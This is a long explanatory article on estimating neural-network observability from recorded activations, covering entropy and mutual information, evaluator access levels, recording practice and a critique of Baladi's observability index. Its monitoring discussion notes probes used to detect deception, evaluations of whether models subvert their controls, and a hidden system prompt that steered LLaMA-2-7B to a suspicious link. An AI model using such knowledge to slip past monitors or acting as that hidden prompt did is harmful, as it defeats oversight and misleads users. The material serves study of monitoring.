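# Estimating a neural network's observability from recorded activations

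## Activations, entropy and three meanings of observability

A neural network's observability is the extent to which an outside observer can recover its internal processing from what that observer can measure. This matters in practice because developers now monitor the internal activity of language models. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) lists uses that include detecting deception and flagging misuse in live services. Such monitoring works only if the internal activity contains something readable. Most attempts to measure how much is readable draw on information theory, and researchers use the word "observability" to mean different things.

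### Hidden states and activation recordings

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function. Training sets the weights. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation, and the list of all activations in one layer is that layer's hidden state.

A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its single hidden layer has two units, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is a − 2b. The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

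| Input (x₁, x₂) | Unit a | Unit b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two middle columns are an activation recording, the stored values of the network's internal units for a set of inputs. The recording does not include the weights. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden state, so no one can distinguish them using the hidden state alone.

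Language models are much larger. Nearly all are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one hidden state per layer for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden state as a running total, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds the results of two modules. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so recording every hidden state for a 1,000-token text produces about 131 million numbers.

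### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Entropy is a property of a distribution of inputs, so a single run of a network has none. We assume the four inputs in the table are equally likely, and write X for the input, Z for the hidden state and Y for the output.

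- The input has four equally likely values, so H(X) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- The hidden state has three values with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so H(Z) = ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Z|Y), is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once an observer has learned Y.

- If the output is 1, the hidden state must be (1, 0), and no uncertainty remains.
- If the output is 0, the hidden state is (0, 0) or (2, 1) with equal chances, which leaves 1 bit. The average is H(Z|Y) = 0.5 bits.

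Mutual information is the difference between these two quantities, I(Z;Y) = H(Z) − H(Z|Y). It measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is symmetric and equals zero only when the variables are independent.

- Starting from the hidden state, I(Z;Y) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.
- Starting from the output, H(Y) = 1 bit and H(Y|Z) = 0, which again gives 1 bit.

The formula describes an observer who knows all the probabilities and has unlimited computing power, so its value is the same whether computing Y from Z takes one addition or a century of calculation.

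The data processing inequality limits what later stages can contain. If Y depends on X only through Z, then I(X;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z).

- In the table, the hidden state carries 1.5 of the input's 2 bits, and the output carries 1 bit.
- The missing half bit, which would settle whether x₁ or x₂ was the 1, disappears in the hidden layer, and no later layer can restore it from the hidden state.

*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) applies the inequality to a whole network, which means that information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next. In a transformer, this rule holds for all the hidden states of a layer taken together, because they depend only on the hidden states one layer down. It does not hold for each position separately, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The hidden state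 at the last token may therefore carry more information about the first word of a prompt at layer 20 than at layer 2.

### What changes when activations are continuous

The toy network's activations take a few whole-number values, but real activations vary almost continuously. For a continuous variable, the usual entropy formula replaces the sum with an integral over a probability density f, −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx. This quantity, called differential entropy, lacks two properties that make discrete entropy easy to interpret.

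Differential entropy can be negative. For example, an activation spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 throughout that range, so its differential entropy is log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit. Since uncertainty cannot be less than zero, differential entropy is not an amount of information in the ordinary sense.

Differential entropy also depends on the scale of measurement. Multiplying an activation by 1,000, as if converting metres to millimetres, raises its differential entropy by log₂ 1,000 bits, so −1 bit becomes about 8.97 bits. In a layer of 4,096 units, doubling every activation adds 4,096 bits. In a simple layered network, doubling those activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves the output for every input exactly the same.

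Sorting activations into bins gives a discrete entropy, which is never negative but depends on the bin width. With fine bins and plenty of data, halving the width adds about one bit per unit. So "layer entropy" here always means the entropy of a layer's hidden states over a set of inputs, with the states discretized by a stated method.

Mutual information does not have the problem with units. Rescaling shifts H(Z) and H(Z|Y) by the same amount, so the shift cancels in their difference. Any other reversible transformation of either variable also leaves mutual information unchanged. The way networks compute creates a difficulty in applying it to hidden states, though it would otherwise seem the natural choice.

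### Deterministic networks

A deterministic network always produces the same hidden states for the same input. The toy network is deterministic, and in theory so are most trained networks once any random elements used in training are turned off. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) treats this as the typical case. A chatbot can still give different replies to the same question because, after the network has computed its hidden states and the probabilities for the next token, the software usually picks that token at random from those probabilities.

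In a deterministic network, the input X determines the hidden state Z, so H(Z|X) = 0, and anyone who has X and can run the network can compute Z exactly. It follows that I(X;Z) = H(Z). *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) notes this identity and calls estimating I(X;Z) in such networks problematic, if not futile.

Suppose the input is one of 10,000 equally likely texts, and no two texts produce exactly the same hidden state. Then the mutual information between input and hidden state, I(X;Z), is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. It has this value at every layer where the hidden states are all distinct, whether the network is trained or has random weights. With continuous inputs and a continuous hidden state, the mutual information is infinite, because fixing the input fixes the hidden state at a single point, which has a differential entropy of minus infinity.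 *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that this happens for almost every non-trivial choice of weights with several common activation functions. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, cover both the finite and continuous cases and conclude that the quantity is vacuous because it does not depend on the network's parameters.

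Because the network is deterministic, a hidden state cannot contain anything about the world that the input and the fixed weights do not determine. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore examines how a model represents, organises and uses information that was already in its input.

Real computers depart slightly from this picture. The arithmetic itself is repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows a graphics processor multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times with identical results. But a server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding.

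Khatri measured the effect in three open models. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of the prompt's hidden states identical to the last bit in two of them. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, the same change moved hidden states by roughly 1% of their length. Across all the comparisons, only 0.076% of verdicts changed for monitors reading the end of the prompt. Generated text was less stable. In bfloat16, a quarter of paired runs had diverged by the twentieth token, and from then on the network was processing different input. Treating the network as deterministic is therefore a good approximation when the text is fixed, but a poor one while the model is still writing the conversation.

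### Three meanings of observability

The oldest meaning comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, where Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term around 1960. A system is observable if its outputs over time determine its internal state. A series of position readings from a car also gives its speed, so position and speed are both observable. Speedometer readings alone don't determine the car's position, because the starting point is unknown. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models, which count as observable if only one internal trajectory fits the text they produce. Observability in this sense is a yes-or-no property, and the observer is someone who has the system's equations and sees its outputs. The toy network is not observable, since an output of 0 fits two different hidden states.

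In *ENTRO-PATH* (May 2026), Baladi, an independent researcher, proposed a graded alternative. Baladi adds up an entropy for each layer, calls the total "path entropy", and defines an observability index Ω that runs from 0 (nothing recoverable) to 1 (fully observable). Ω is meant to measure the share of path entropy that an observer who sees only the output could recover. Calculating Ω requires much more than the output, because the protocol in the ENTRO-PATH documentation starts by recording activations at every layer. On the toy network, if "entropy" means layer entropy and only the hidden layer counts, 1 bit out of 1.5 is recoverable from the output, a share of two thirds. Control engineers already use "observability index" for something unrelated, a whole number that counts how many successive outputs are worth collecting.

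The third meaning involves a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from recorded hidden states while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations and a constant. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (April 2026), Carmichael equates observability with linear readability. Carmichael measures how well a linear probe predicts a model's error on each token, beyond what the model's confidence and the overall size of its activations already reveal. The probe is the observer here, and unlike the other two observers, it uses the network's internal activations. In the toy network, for example, unit b shows exactly whether both inputs are 1, while an output of 0 leaves the two possibilities equally likely.

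### Information that is present, extractable or used

Information about a target is present in a hidden state if the mutual information between the two is above zero. It is extractable by a given observer if that observer can read the target from the hidden state. The network uses the information if it affects what the network later computes.

The toy network shows that information can be present without being easy to extract. The raw inputs fully determine the output, so they contain 1 bit about it, and the hidden state contains the same 1 bit. Yet a linear probe on the raw inputs can get at most three of the four cases right, whereas on the hidden state the sum a − 2b gets all four. The layer adds no information, in line with the data processing inequality, but it puts the existing information into a form that a linear probe can use. Mutual information is the same for the inputs and the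 hidden state, so some researchers instead measure usable information, the reduction in uncertainty that a stated class of predictors can achieve.

We can separate extraction from use by adding a third hidden unit, c = x₁, with an output weight of zero. A probe on c recovers x₁ perfectly, but setting c to any other value does not change the output.

Large networks and brains show the same gap. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to work on human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. They also cite language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which researchers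 removed a property from the hidden states and measured the effect on behaviour. Probe accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise treats probe accuracy as a measure of availability, not causal use.

Hu and colleagues recommend testing whether a network uses a piece of information by removing or changing it and checking whether later computation shifts as expected. None of the three kinds of observability includes this test. Control-theoretic observability and Baladi's index both concern what the output determines about the internal state. Carmichael's measure concerns what a linear probe can extract, and Carmichael says it does not show what the model's own computation uses.

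## What can be recorded without the weights

Few outside observers can change a network's hidden states to test what it uses, and many cannot even read them. The estimates they can make therefore depend on the access the developer provides.

### Levels of access

| What the observer gets | What the observer can estimate |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often each output occurs, and how well the output predicts some target |
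| Output probabilities | The entropy of the next token for each prompt, without repeated sampling |
| A fixed log of hidden states | Layer entropy, mutual information, probe accuracy and input reconstruction, for the logged inputs only |
| Hidden states for inputs of the observer's choice | The same quantities for any inputs, including repeats and matched pairs |
| Gradients | How much a small change in each activation would change the output |
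| Full weights | All of the above, and the effect of removing or replacing any part of a hidden state |

Output probabilities save a lot of sampling. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9, an observer who sees only text needs about 225 answers to estimate that figure with a standard error of 2 percentage points, while an observer who sees the probabilities needs one query. With enough queries, an observer can also use the probabilities to work out the width of the network. A transformer computes a score for each possible next token by multiplying its last hidden state by a fixed matrix, so if the hidden state has 4,096 units, the score vectors span at most 4,096 dimensions, however large the vocabulary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list this kind of leak among the security risks of sharing probabilities in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability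 Evaluations*.

A fixed log limits the observer to inputs that someone else chose. If every French text in the log is a recipe, a probe for French may actually detect cooking. An observer who can submit inputs can test this by adding French legal texts and English recipes.

The gradient of the output with respect to a unit gives a first indication of whether the network uses that unit. The gradient is zero for the toy network's extra unit c, which does not affect the output. Gradients describe only small changes, so a larger change to a unit may have an effect that the gradient does not predict.

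He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The price of knowing how a network computes* that even observers with full weights have to measure a model on a finite sample of prompts, because there are too many possible prompts to list. Charnock and colleagues explain that a developer can offer some of the more powerful tools without handing over the weights, through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

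Evaluators often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they disagree about what grey-box means. For Charnock and colleagues, grey-box access can include output probabilities and hidden states. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not to the model's internals. An evaluator with "grey-box access" may therefore be able to train a probe, or may have no activations to train one on.

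### What outside evaluators had in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes third-party access to the internals of leading models as "highly limited". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access included the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. For a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists API access to two versions of the model and its raw chain of thought, but does not list hidden states. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.

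Outside evaluators also had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that they had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

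In November, OpenAI began bringing assessors inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six with "scoped rules of access" will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

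The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's safety programme but argued that it gives less than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Safety researchers made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Working on site makes it easier to record hidden states, but assessors may do so only if the agreed scope allows it. Most published research on hidden states therefore uses open models, whose weights anyone can download.

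### Choices in making a recording

An observer who can read hidden states has to decide which ones to keep. At 16 bits per number, all the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for a 1,000-token text take up about 262 megabytes, so 10,000 such texts would take up 2.6 terabytes. Keeping only one layer's hidden state at the last token of each text would reduce that total to 82 megabytes.

The last token is a common choice because each position in a language model receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last can reflect the whole input. But the most informative layer and position vary with the task, so comparing several is worthwhile. When He and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls whether a model refuses a request, they took candidates from every layer and each of the last five positions in the prompt. Applying the data processing inequality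 from layer to layer requires the hidden states at all positions.

Some researchers average the hidden states over all tokens, a step called pooling, to get one vector per text. Pooling cannot add information and usually loses some.

- It loses order. If the toy network processes (0, 0) and then (1, 1), its average hidden state is (1, 0.5), and the reverse order gives the same average.
- It dilutes brief signals. If a unit reaches 50 at one token in a 1,000-token text and stays at 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.05. Taking the maximum preserves the 50 but not when or how often it occurred.

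Numerical precision affects entropy estimates. Between 1 and 2, the values that bfloat16 can represent are 1/128 apart, and between 64 and 128 they are 0.5 apart. The format therefore sorts activations into bins that are wider for larger activations, and saving the results in 32 bits afterwards does not restore the lost detail. Low precision can also limit how well a decoder recovers the input, and it makes measurements less repeatable. In one half-precision experiment by He and colleagues, repeating the same intervention could change the result for one prompt pair in 1,000. An observer should note the number format and batch size, and record activations for some inputs twice.

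Tokens from the same document are not independent, because they share a topic and an author, and because attention carries information from one to another. If a document contributes tokens to both the training set and the test set, a probe can score well by recognising the document. The observer should therefore assign each document to only one set. Prompts built from the same template should also stay in one set. He et al. built one set of prompts from 12 templates and 149 names, and splitting those prompts at random would almost certainly put every template in both the training set and the test set.

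Correlation between tokens in the same document also reduces how much information a recording provides. For estimating an average, such as a probe's error rate, N tokens from documents of m tokens each are about as informative as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tokens, where ρ is the correlation between two tokens in the same document. With 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each and ρ = 0.1, the million tokens are about as informative as 9,900 independent tokens.

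The observer should compare the number of samples with the number of units recorded. In a layer of 4,096 units, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to 4,097 hidden states in general position. With 8,194 such states, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. High training accuracy therefore means little at these sizes, and wider layers need more training tokens.

### When the text determines the hidden states

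Recording a network's hidden states would be unnecessary if its outputs already determined them. In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs determine its initial state, and reconstructible if they determine its current state. Both definitions assume that the observer knows the system's equations, which for a neural network include the weights.

Liu and colleagues define a language model's state as the last c tokens, where c is the model's context length. At each step, the oldest token drops out and the newly generated token enters. After c steps, the window contains only the model's own output, which the observer has seen, so the observer knows the entire state and can compute every hidden state from it. An observer who knows the full prompt knows the state from the start.

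The proof relies only on the fact that the output text becomes the next input. The result is of limited use to an observer without the weights, because the observer cannot calculate the hidden states even though the text determines them.

The guarantee can fail if the model feeds back a vector instead of a token. Liu and colleagues prove this by constructing a model whose state always stays within a bounded region where every state produces the same visible output, so an observer can't tell which state it started in. No one would deploy such a model, but the construction rules out any general guarantee that deterministic networks are observable.

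Hidden system prompts, which a provider adds and the user does not see, are a more realistic obstacle. Liu and colleagues tried 100 one-token system prompts on two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, always choosing the most probable next token. Even with 100 tokens of output, the largest group of system prompts that produced identical text was about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. In a test on GPT-2, a user prompt optimised to tell system prompts apart reduced the largest group to about 1% but did not eliminate it. In another test, a hidden prompt made LLaMA-2-7B produce the same first sentence as a harmless prompt did, and then direct the user to a suspicious link.

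Different system prompts nearly always produced different internal trajectories, even when the output text was the same. Choosing the top token hides any difference in the output probabilities that does not change which token is most likely, so an observer with the full probabilities could probably have told most of these trajectories apart.

### How many units an observer must watch

An observer may be able to record only some of a network's units. If the network is linear, the observer can use Kálmán's rank condition to check whether those units are enough to determine the network's full state. Suppose the state changes according to x(t+1) = Ax(t) and the observer records Cx(t). The observer stacks the matrices C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of units. The system is observable if the stacked matrix has rank n, because the recordings then give n independent equations for the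 n unknown initial activations.

For the car described earlier, the unknowns are position and speed. At constant speed, each step adds the speed to the position. Measuring the position therefore gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent. Measuring the speed gives the row (0, 1) twice, so those rows are not independent.

The ReLU function, max(0, z), makes this harder because it turns every negative value into zero. Sun, Ching and Akutsu (2026), in *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks*, study recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at each step. They prove that if all n units use ReLU and can start at any real values, the observer must watch at least n/2 of them. The proof assumes that the observer watches fewer than half and finds two starting states that look identical:

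1. Fix the starting values of the watched units. More than n/2 starting values remain free.
2. Move the free values far in some direction, and then equally far in the opposite direction. Each unit that depends on them is switched on at one end and off at the other, so at one of the two ends at most n/2 of these units are on.
3. There are now more free values than active units that depend on them, so the free values can change in some way that leaves all the active units as they were.
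4. Make a small change of that kind. The units that were off stay at zero, so the two starting states lead to the same state after one step, and their outputs are identical from then on.

A three-unit network shows why recording units in pairs is useful. Its update rules are x₁(t+1) = max(0, x₂(t)), x₂(t+1) = max(0, x₁(t)) and x₃(t+1) = max(0, −x₁(t)). If x₁ starts at −5, then one step later x₂ is 0 and x₃ is 5. Subtracting x₃ from x₂ recovers −5, but a recording of x₂ alone is the same whether x₁ started at −5 or −6.

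Sun and colleagues also construct networks in which recording exactly half the units is enough, so the bound cannot be improved in general. The bound depends on which starting values are possible. If all weights, constants and starting values are zero or positive, ReLU leaves every value unchanged, so the rank condition applies and recording a single unit can be enough. A single unit is also enough in some networks of on-off units. In one four-unit example, five successive readings of one unit distinguish all 16 starting states.

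The theorem applies to a recurrent network that can start from any real values. A transformer's hidden states come from actual texts, so the theorem does not imply that an observer must record half the units of a language model. One finely measured unit could in principle distinguish 10,000 texts, although the observer might find its activation very hard to decode.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

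Partial recordings can still settle questions that outputs cannot. He and colleagues compare two small networks of four on-off units with random errors.

- In the recurrent parity network, each unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85.
- In the feed-forward chain, the first unit is a coin toss, and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697.

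The experimenter sets unit 1 as the input and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 of the parity network or unit 3 of the chain. In the parity network, the input reaches the output through units 2, 3 and 4, so it counts three times, which has the same effect on parity as counting once. The other starting values each count twice and cancel out, so the output is the input plus random errors.

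The errors combine by multiplication once each probability p is converted to 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin toss. The four converted values are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, and their product is about 0.155. The output therefore matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578. In the chain, two copying steps at about 0.394 each also multiply to 0.155. The two networks behave identically from all 16 starting states, so no number of these input-output trials can distinguish them.

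Recording unit 2 after the first update distinguishes the chain from the parity network. In the chain, unit 2 tends to match the input, whereas in the parity network it tends to match the input when units 3 and 4 are equal and to be the opposite when they differ. He and colleagues assume a sensor that misreads 10% of trials and an experimenter who uses all the starting states equally often. Each trial gives about 0.17 nats of evidence on average. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3 nats, which takes about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

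These figures assume that the experimenter knows both candidate networks exactly and only has to choose between them. The tie also holds only for outputs read after two updates; corresponding readings after one or three would distinguish the networks. But He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen number of updates, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input-output behaviour.

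Unrecorded units can leave a similar gap. In a five-unit parity network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend only on the product of those two units' converted reliabilities. The pairs 0.40 and 0.80, and 0.50 and 0.64, both multiply to 0.32, and they produced the same recordings at every length tested, apart from rounding error. Recording the same three units for longer would not distinguish the pairs. Setting one unrecorded unit to a chosen value once, then reading the three recorded units, did distinguish them, with outcome probabilities differing by up to 1.8 percentage points.

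## Path entropy and the observability index

Baladi, an independent researcher, proposed the observability index, Ω. The only results in its documentation are figures that Baladi labels illustrative. The definitions are still worth checking closely because they combine entropy and mutual information in ways that seem natural but fail in deterministic networks.

### Definitions and protocol

Baladi considers a network of L layers with input x and output y, in which each hidden state hₗ depends on the previous one, hₗ₋₁. The input counts as h₀. ENTRO-PATH builds the index in five steps:

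1. The local path entropy of a layer, H_path(l), is the entropy of P(hₗ | hₗ₋₁), the probabilities of the layer's possible states given the previous layer's state.
2. The cumulative path entropy, H_path, is the sum of the local path entropies.
3. A layer is "reducible" if I(hₗ; M(y)) ≥ H_path(l) − δ*, where M is some way of processing the output. The tolerance δ* is ε times the largest local path entropy in the network, and the user chooses ε between 0 and 1.
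4. The reducible path entropy, H_red, is the sum of I(hₗ; M(y)) over the reducible layers only. The irreducible path entropy is the rest, H_irr = H_path − H_red.
5. The observability index is Ω = 1 − H_irr/H_path, which equals H_red/H_path.

In *Irreducible Path Entropy in Neural Networks*, Baladi (2026) also defines "entropic leakage" as H_path − I(x; h_L) and interprets a large value as uncertainty that the network introduces and that the retained input information does not explain.

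M does not affect which layers are reducible. By the data processing inequality, processing the output cannot increase its mutual information with a hidden state, so the best choice is to leave the output unchanged. The calculations below therefore use I(hₗ; y).

To estimate Ω, Baladi sets out a four-step protocol:

1. Record the hidden states at every layer for every input in a dataset.
2. Estimate each layer's entropy from the recorded states with a k-nearest-neighbour estimator, which works from the distances between neighbouring points.
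3. Estimate the mutual information between each layer and the output, using either binned activations or a neural network, to obtain H_red.
4. Compute Ω.

The user must keep the weights, dataset, random seed and estimator settings fixed, and use the same binning scheme at every layer. The protocol has no step for choosing ε or applying the threshold.

### The published figures

In the documentation's table of six architectures, Ω falls from 0.91 for a two-layer network to 0.39 for a 24-layer transformer, while path entropy rises from 0.31 to 2.05 nats. According to a note under the table, these values are illustrative and specific architectures need empirical calibration, so the table is not evidence that transformers or deeper networks are harder to observe.

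The figures are also inconsistent. The same documentation gives a mean Ω of 94.7% for reducible networks, but the highest value in the table is 0.91, and the four networks listed as reducible average 0.74.

Baladi registered the project on the Open Science Framework, a public research registry, on 20 May 2026 and released a software package whose 19 automated tests all pass. These tests check the code but do not show that Ω measures observability. The project is part of a larger one-person programme. EntropyLab's *Technical Documentation · API Reference · Grand Unification Framework* lists ten other projects, with Baladi as principal investigator.

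### The defined entropy is zero in a deterministic network

The first definition concerns the uncertainty about a layer once the previous layer is known. In a deterministic network, the previous state fixes the next one, so a single state has probability 1 and the entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. Every local path entropy is therefore zero, so H_path is also zero and Ω is undefined (0/0).

Baladi's own conditions lead to this result. The requirement of fixed weights excludes random changes while the network runs. The documentation gives the example of Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Without such changes, the network has no randomness for the first definition to measure.

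Allowing randomness would make the quantity positive, but it would then mostly measure the added randomness. Suppose dropout switches off each of 768 active units with probability 0.1. Each unit contributes about 0.47 bits, so the layer has a local path entropy of about 360 bits whatever the network has learned. Gaussian noise has a similar effect. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, study networks in which every hidden unit receives independent noise of a fixed size. Given the previous layer, only the noise is uncertain, so the differential entropy depends on the noise level and the number of units, not on the weights.

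The protocol avoids the zero by estimating the marginal entropy H(hₗ) instead. Its second step uses all the recorded states of a layer together, without conditioning on the previous layer, so the estimate reflects how varied the hidden states are across the dataset. If the states are discrete, H(hₗ) is the layer entropy defined earlier.

### Adding layer entropies counts the same uncertainty repeatedly

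Consider a network with eight equally likely inputs, the three-bit strings from 000 to 111. Each of its three hidden layers gives every input a different hidden state. The output is the first bit of the input, so it is 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half.

Each hidden layer has eight equally likely states, so its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The three layer entropies add up to 9 bits, but the path entropy is at most 3 bits because the input determines every hidden state and there are only eight possible inputs.

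The chain rule for entropy gives the exact figure. The joint entropy of several variables is the entropy of the first, plus the entropy of the second given the first, and so on:

H(h₁, h₂, h₃) = H(h₁) + H(h₂ | h₁) + H(h₃ | h₁, h₂)

The first term is 3 bits, and the other two are zero because each layer determines the next. The joint entropy is therefore 3 bits, and the sum of 9 bits counts the same uncertainty three times. In any deterministic feed-forward network with discrete states, the joint entropy of the path equals the entropy of the first hidden layer, regardless of how many layers follow.

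The chain rule also explains why Baladi's second definition sums over the layers. For a feed-forward network with random elements, the sum of the conditional entropies H(hₗ | hₗ₋₁) equals the entropy of the whole path given the input, so the first two definitions are consistent. The sum is no longer valid when the protocol replaces the conditional entropies with marginal ones.

Layers that merge inputs reduce the overlap but do not remove it. *Flow of Information in Feed-Forward Deep Neural Networks* (2016) shows that the entropy lost between two layers equals the average uncertainty about which of the merged states occurred. In the small network from the first section, that average is 0.5 bits, so the entropy falls from 1.5 bits in the hidden layer to 1 bit in the output. These two entropies add up to 2.5 bits, but the joint entropy of the two layers is 1.5 bits.

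The double counting also affects entropic leakage. In the eight-input network, leakage is 9 − 3 = 6 bits, although no layer loses or adds any information. A fourth hidden layer of the same kind would raise it to 9 bits. Applying the first definition as written instead gives a leakage of 0 − 3 = −3 bits.

Other researchers have added up layer entropies without treating the total as an amount of uncertainty. In *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, Janik and Witaszczyk (2020) define a layer's complexity as the entropy of its pattern of on and off ReLU units. They also define a joint entropy for all layers and a sum of the layer entropies, which they call "additive complexity", but they mostly report layers one at a time. They note that the joint entropy is hard to estimate for deep networks because there are so many possible patterns.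 A single layer of 64 units has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns.

Janik and Witaszczyk also measure overlap between the units within a layer. They subtract the units' joint entropy from the sum of their individual entropies, then divide the result by that sum. The same formula applied to the three layers of the eight-input network gives (9 − 3)/9, so two thirds of the path entropy is repetition.

### Every complete layer has the same mutual information with the output

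The numerator of Ω has a different problem. In a deterministic feed-forward network, each hidden layer determines the output, so H(y | hₗ) = 0. For a discrete output, it follows that

I(hₗ; y) = H(y) − H(y | hₗ) = H(y)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the layer. In the eight-input network, every hidden layer has 1 bit of mutual information with the output, and a network with random weights and a balanced yes-or-no output would also have 1 bit at every hidden layer. Sampling the output from the network's probabilities lowers this value but keeps it equal across layers, because every layer determines those probabilities.

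The result requires a complete layer state, meaning a set of activations that all information must pass through on its way from input to output. In a transformer, this includes the hidden states at all token positions. If a network has connections that skip a layer, an observer who records only that layer will miss information. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, explain that the units in such networks must be grouped so that nothing bypasses a group.

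Kolchinsky and colleagues prove a related result about the correct labels rather than the network's own outputs. If a classifier makes no errors, every layer has the maximum possible mutual information with the labels. Fano's inequality, which they use in the proof, also covers classifiers that make a few errors. With ten equally common classes and a 1% error rate, every layer's mutual information with the labels is within about 0.11 bits of the 3.32-bit maximum.

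Given these results, Ω measures little. Without the threshold, Ω is the entropy of the output divided by the average layer entropy. If every input has its own hidden state at every layer, the average layer entropy equals the entropy of the input.

- **Depth has no effect.** The eight-input network has an Ω of 1/3 with three hidden layers, and would also have an Ω of 1/3 with 30.
- **The size of the dataset has a large effect.** For a balanced yes-or-no output, Ω is 1/3 with eight equally likely inputs, 1/10 with 1,024 and 1/20 with about a million. The network could be the same in all three cases.

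Baladi states that Ω never increases with depth when layer entropy is constant. This is true, but only because Ω stays constant in that case. Ω increases if extra layers merge some inputs while leaving the output unchanged. For example, adding a fourth hidden layer with an entropy of 2 bits to the eight-input network gives an Ω of 4/11, or about 0.36. These formulas don't support the decline with depth shown in the illustrative table.

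The table's path entropies are also implausibly low for sums of discrete layer entropies. Each layer must have at least as much entropy as the output it determines. For a balanced yes-or-no output, that minimum is 0.69 nats per layer, or 16.6 nats for 24 layers. A total of 2.05 nats is possible only if the network gives the same answer to about 98% of the inputs.

### The reducibility threshold can switch Ω on or off

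Applying the threshold makes the result depend on ε. The largest layer entropy in the eight-input network is 3 bits, and each layer has 1 bit of mutual information with the output.

| ε | Tolerance δ* | Mutual information required | Reducible layers | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | None | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 bits | 0.9 bits | All three | 3/9 = 1/3 |

The network, the inputs and the output are identical in both rows. Ω jumps directly from 0 to 1/3 when ε reaches 2/3. Baladi describes smaller values of ε as stricter but does not say how to choose one. If the output counts as a fourth layer, the two values of Ω become 0.1 and 0.4. The two-thirds share calculated for the small network in the first section also depends on ε, since Ω is 0 for that network if ε is below 1/3.

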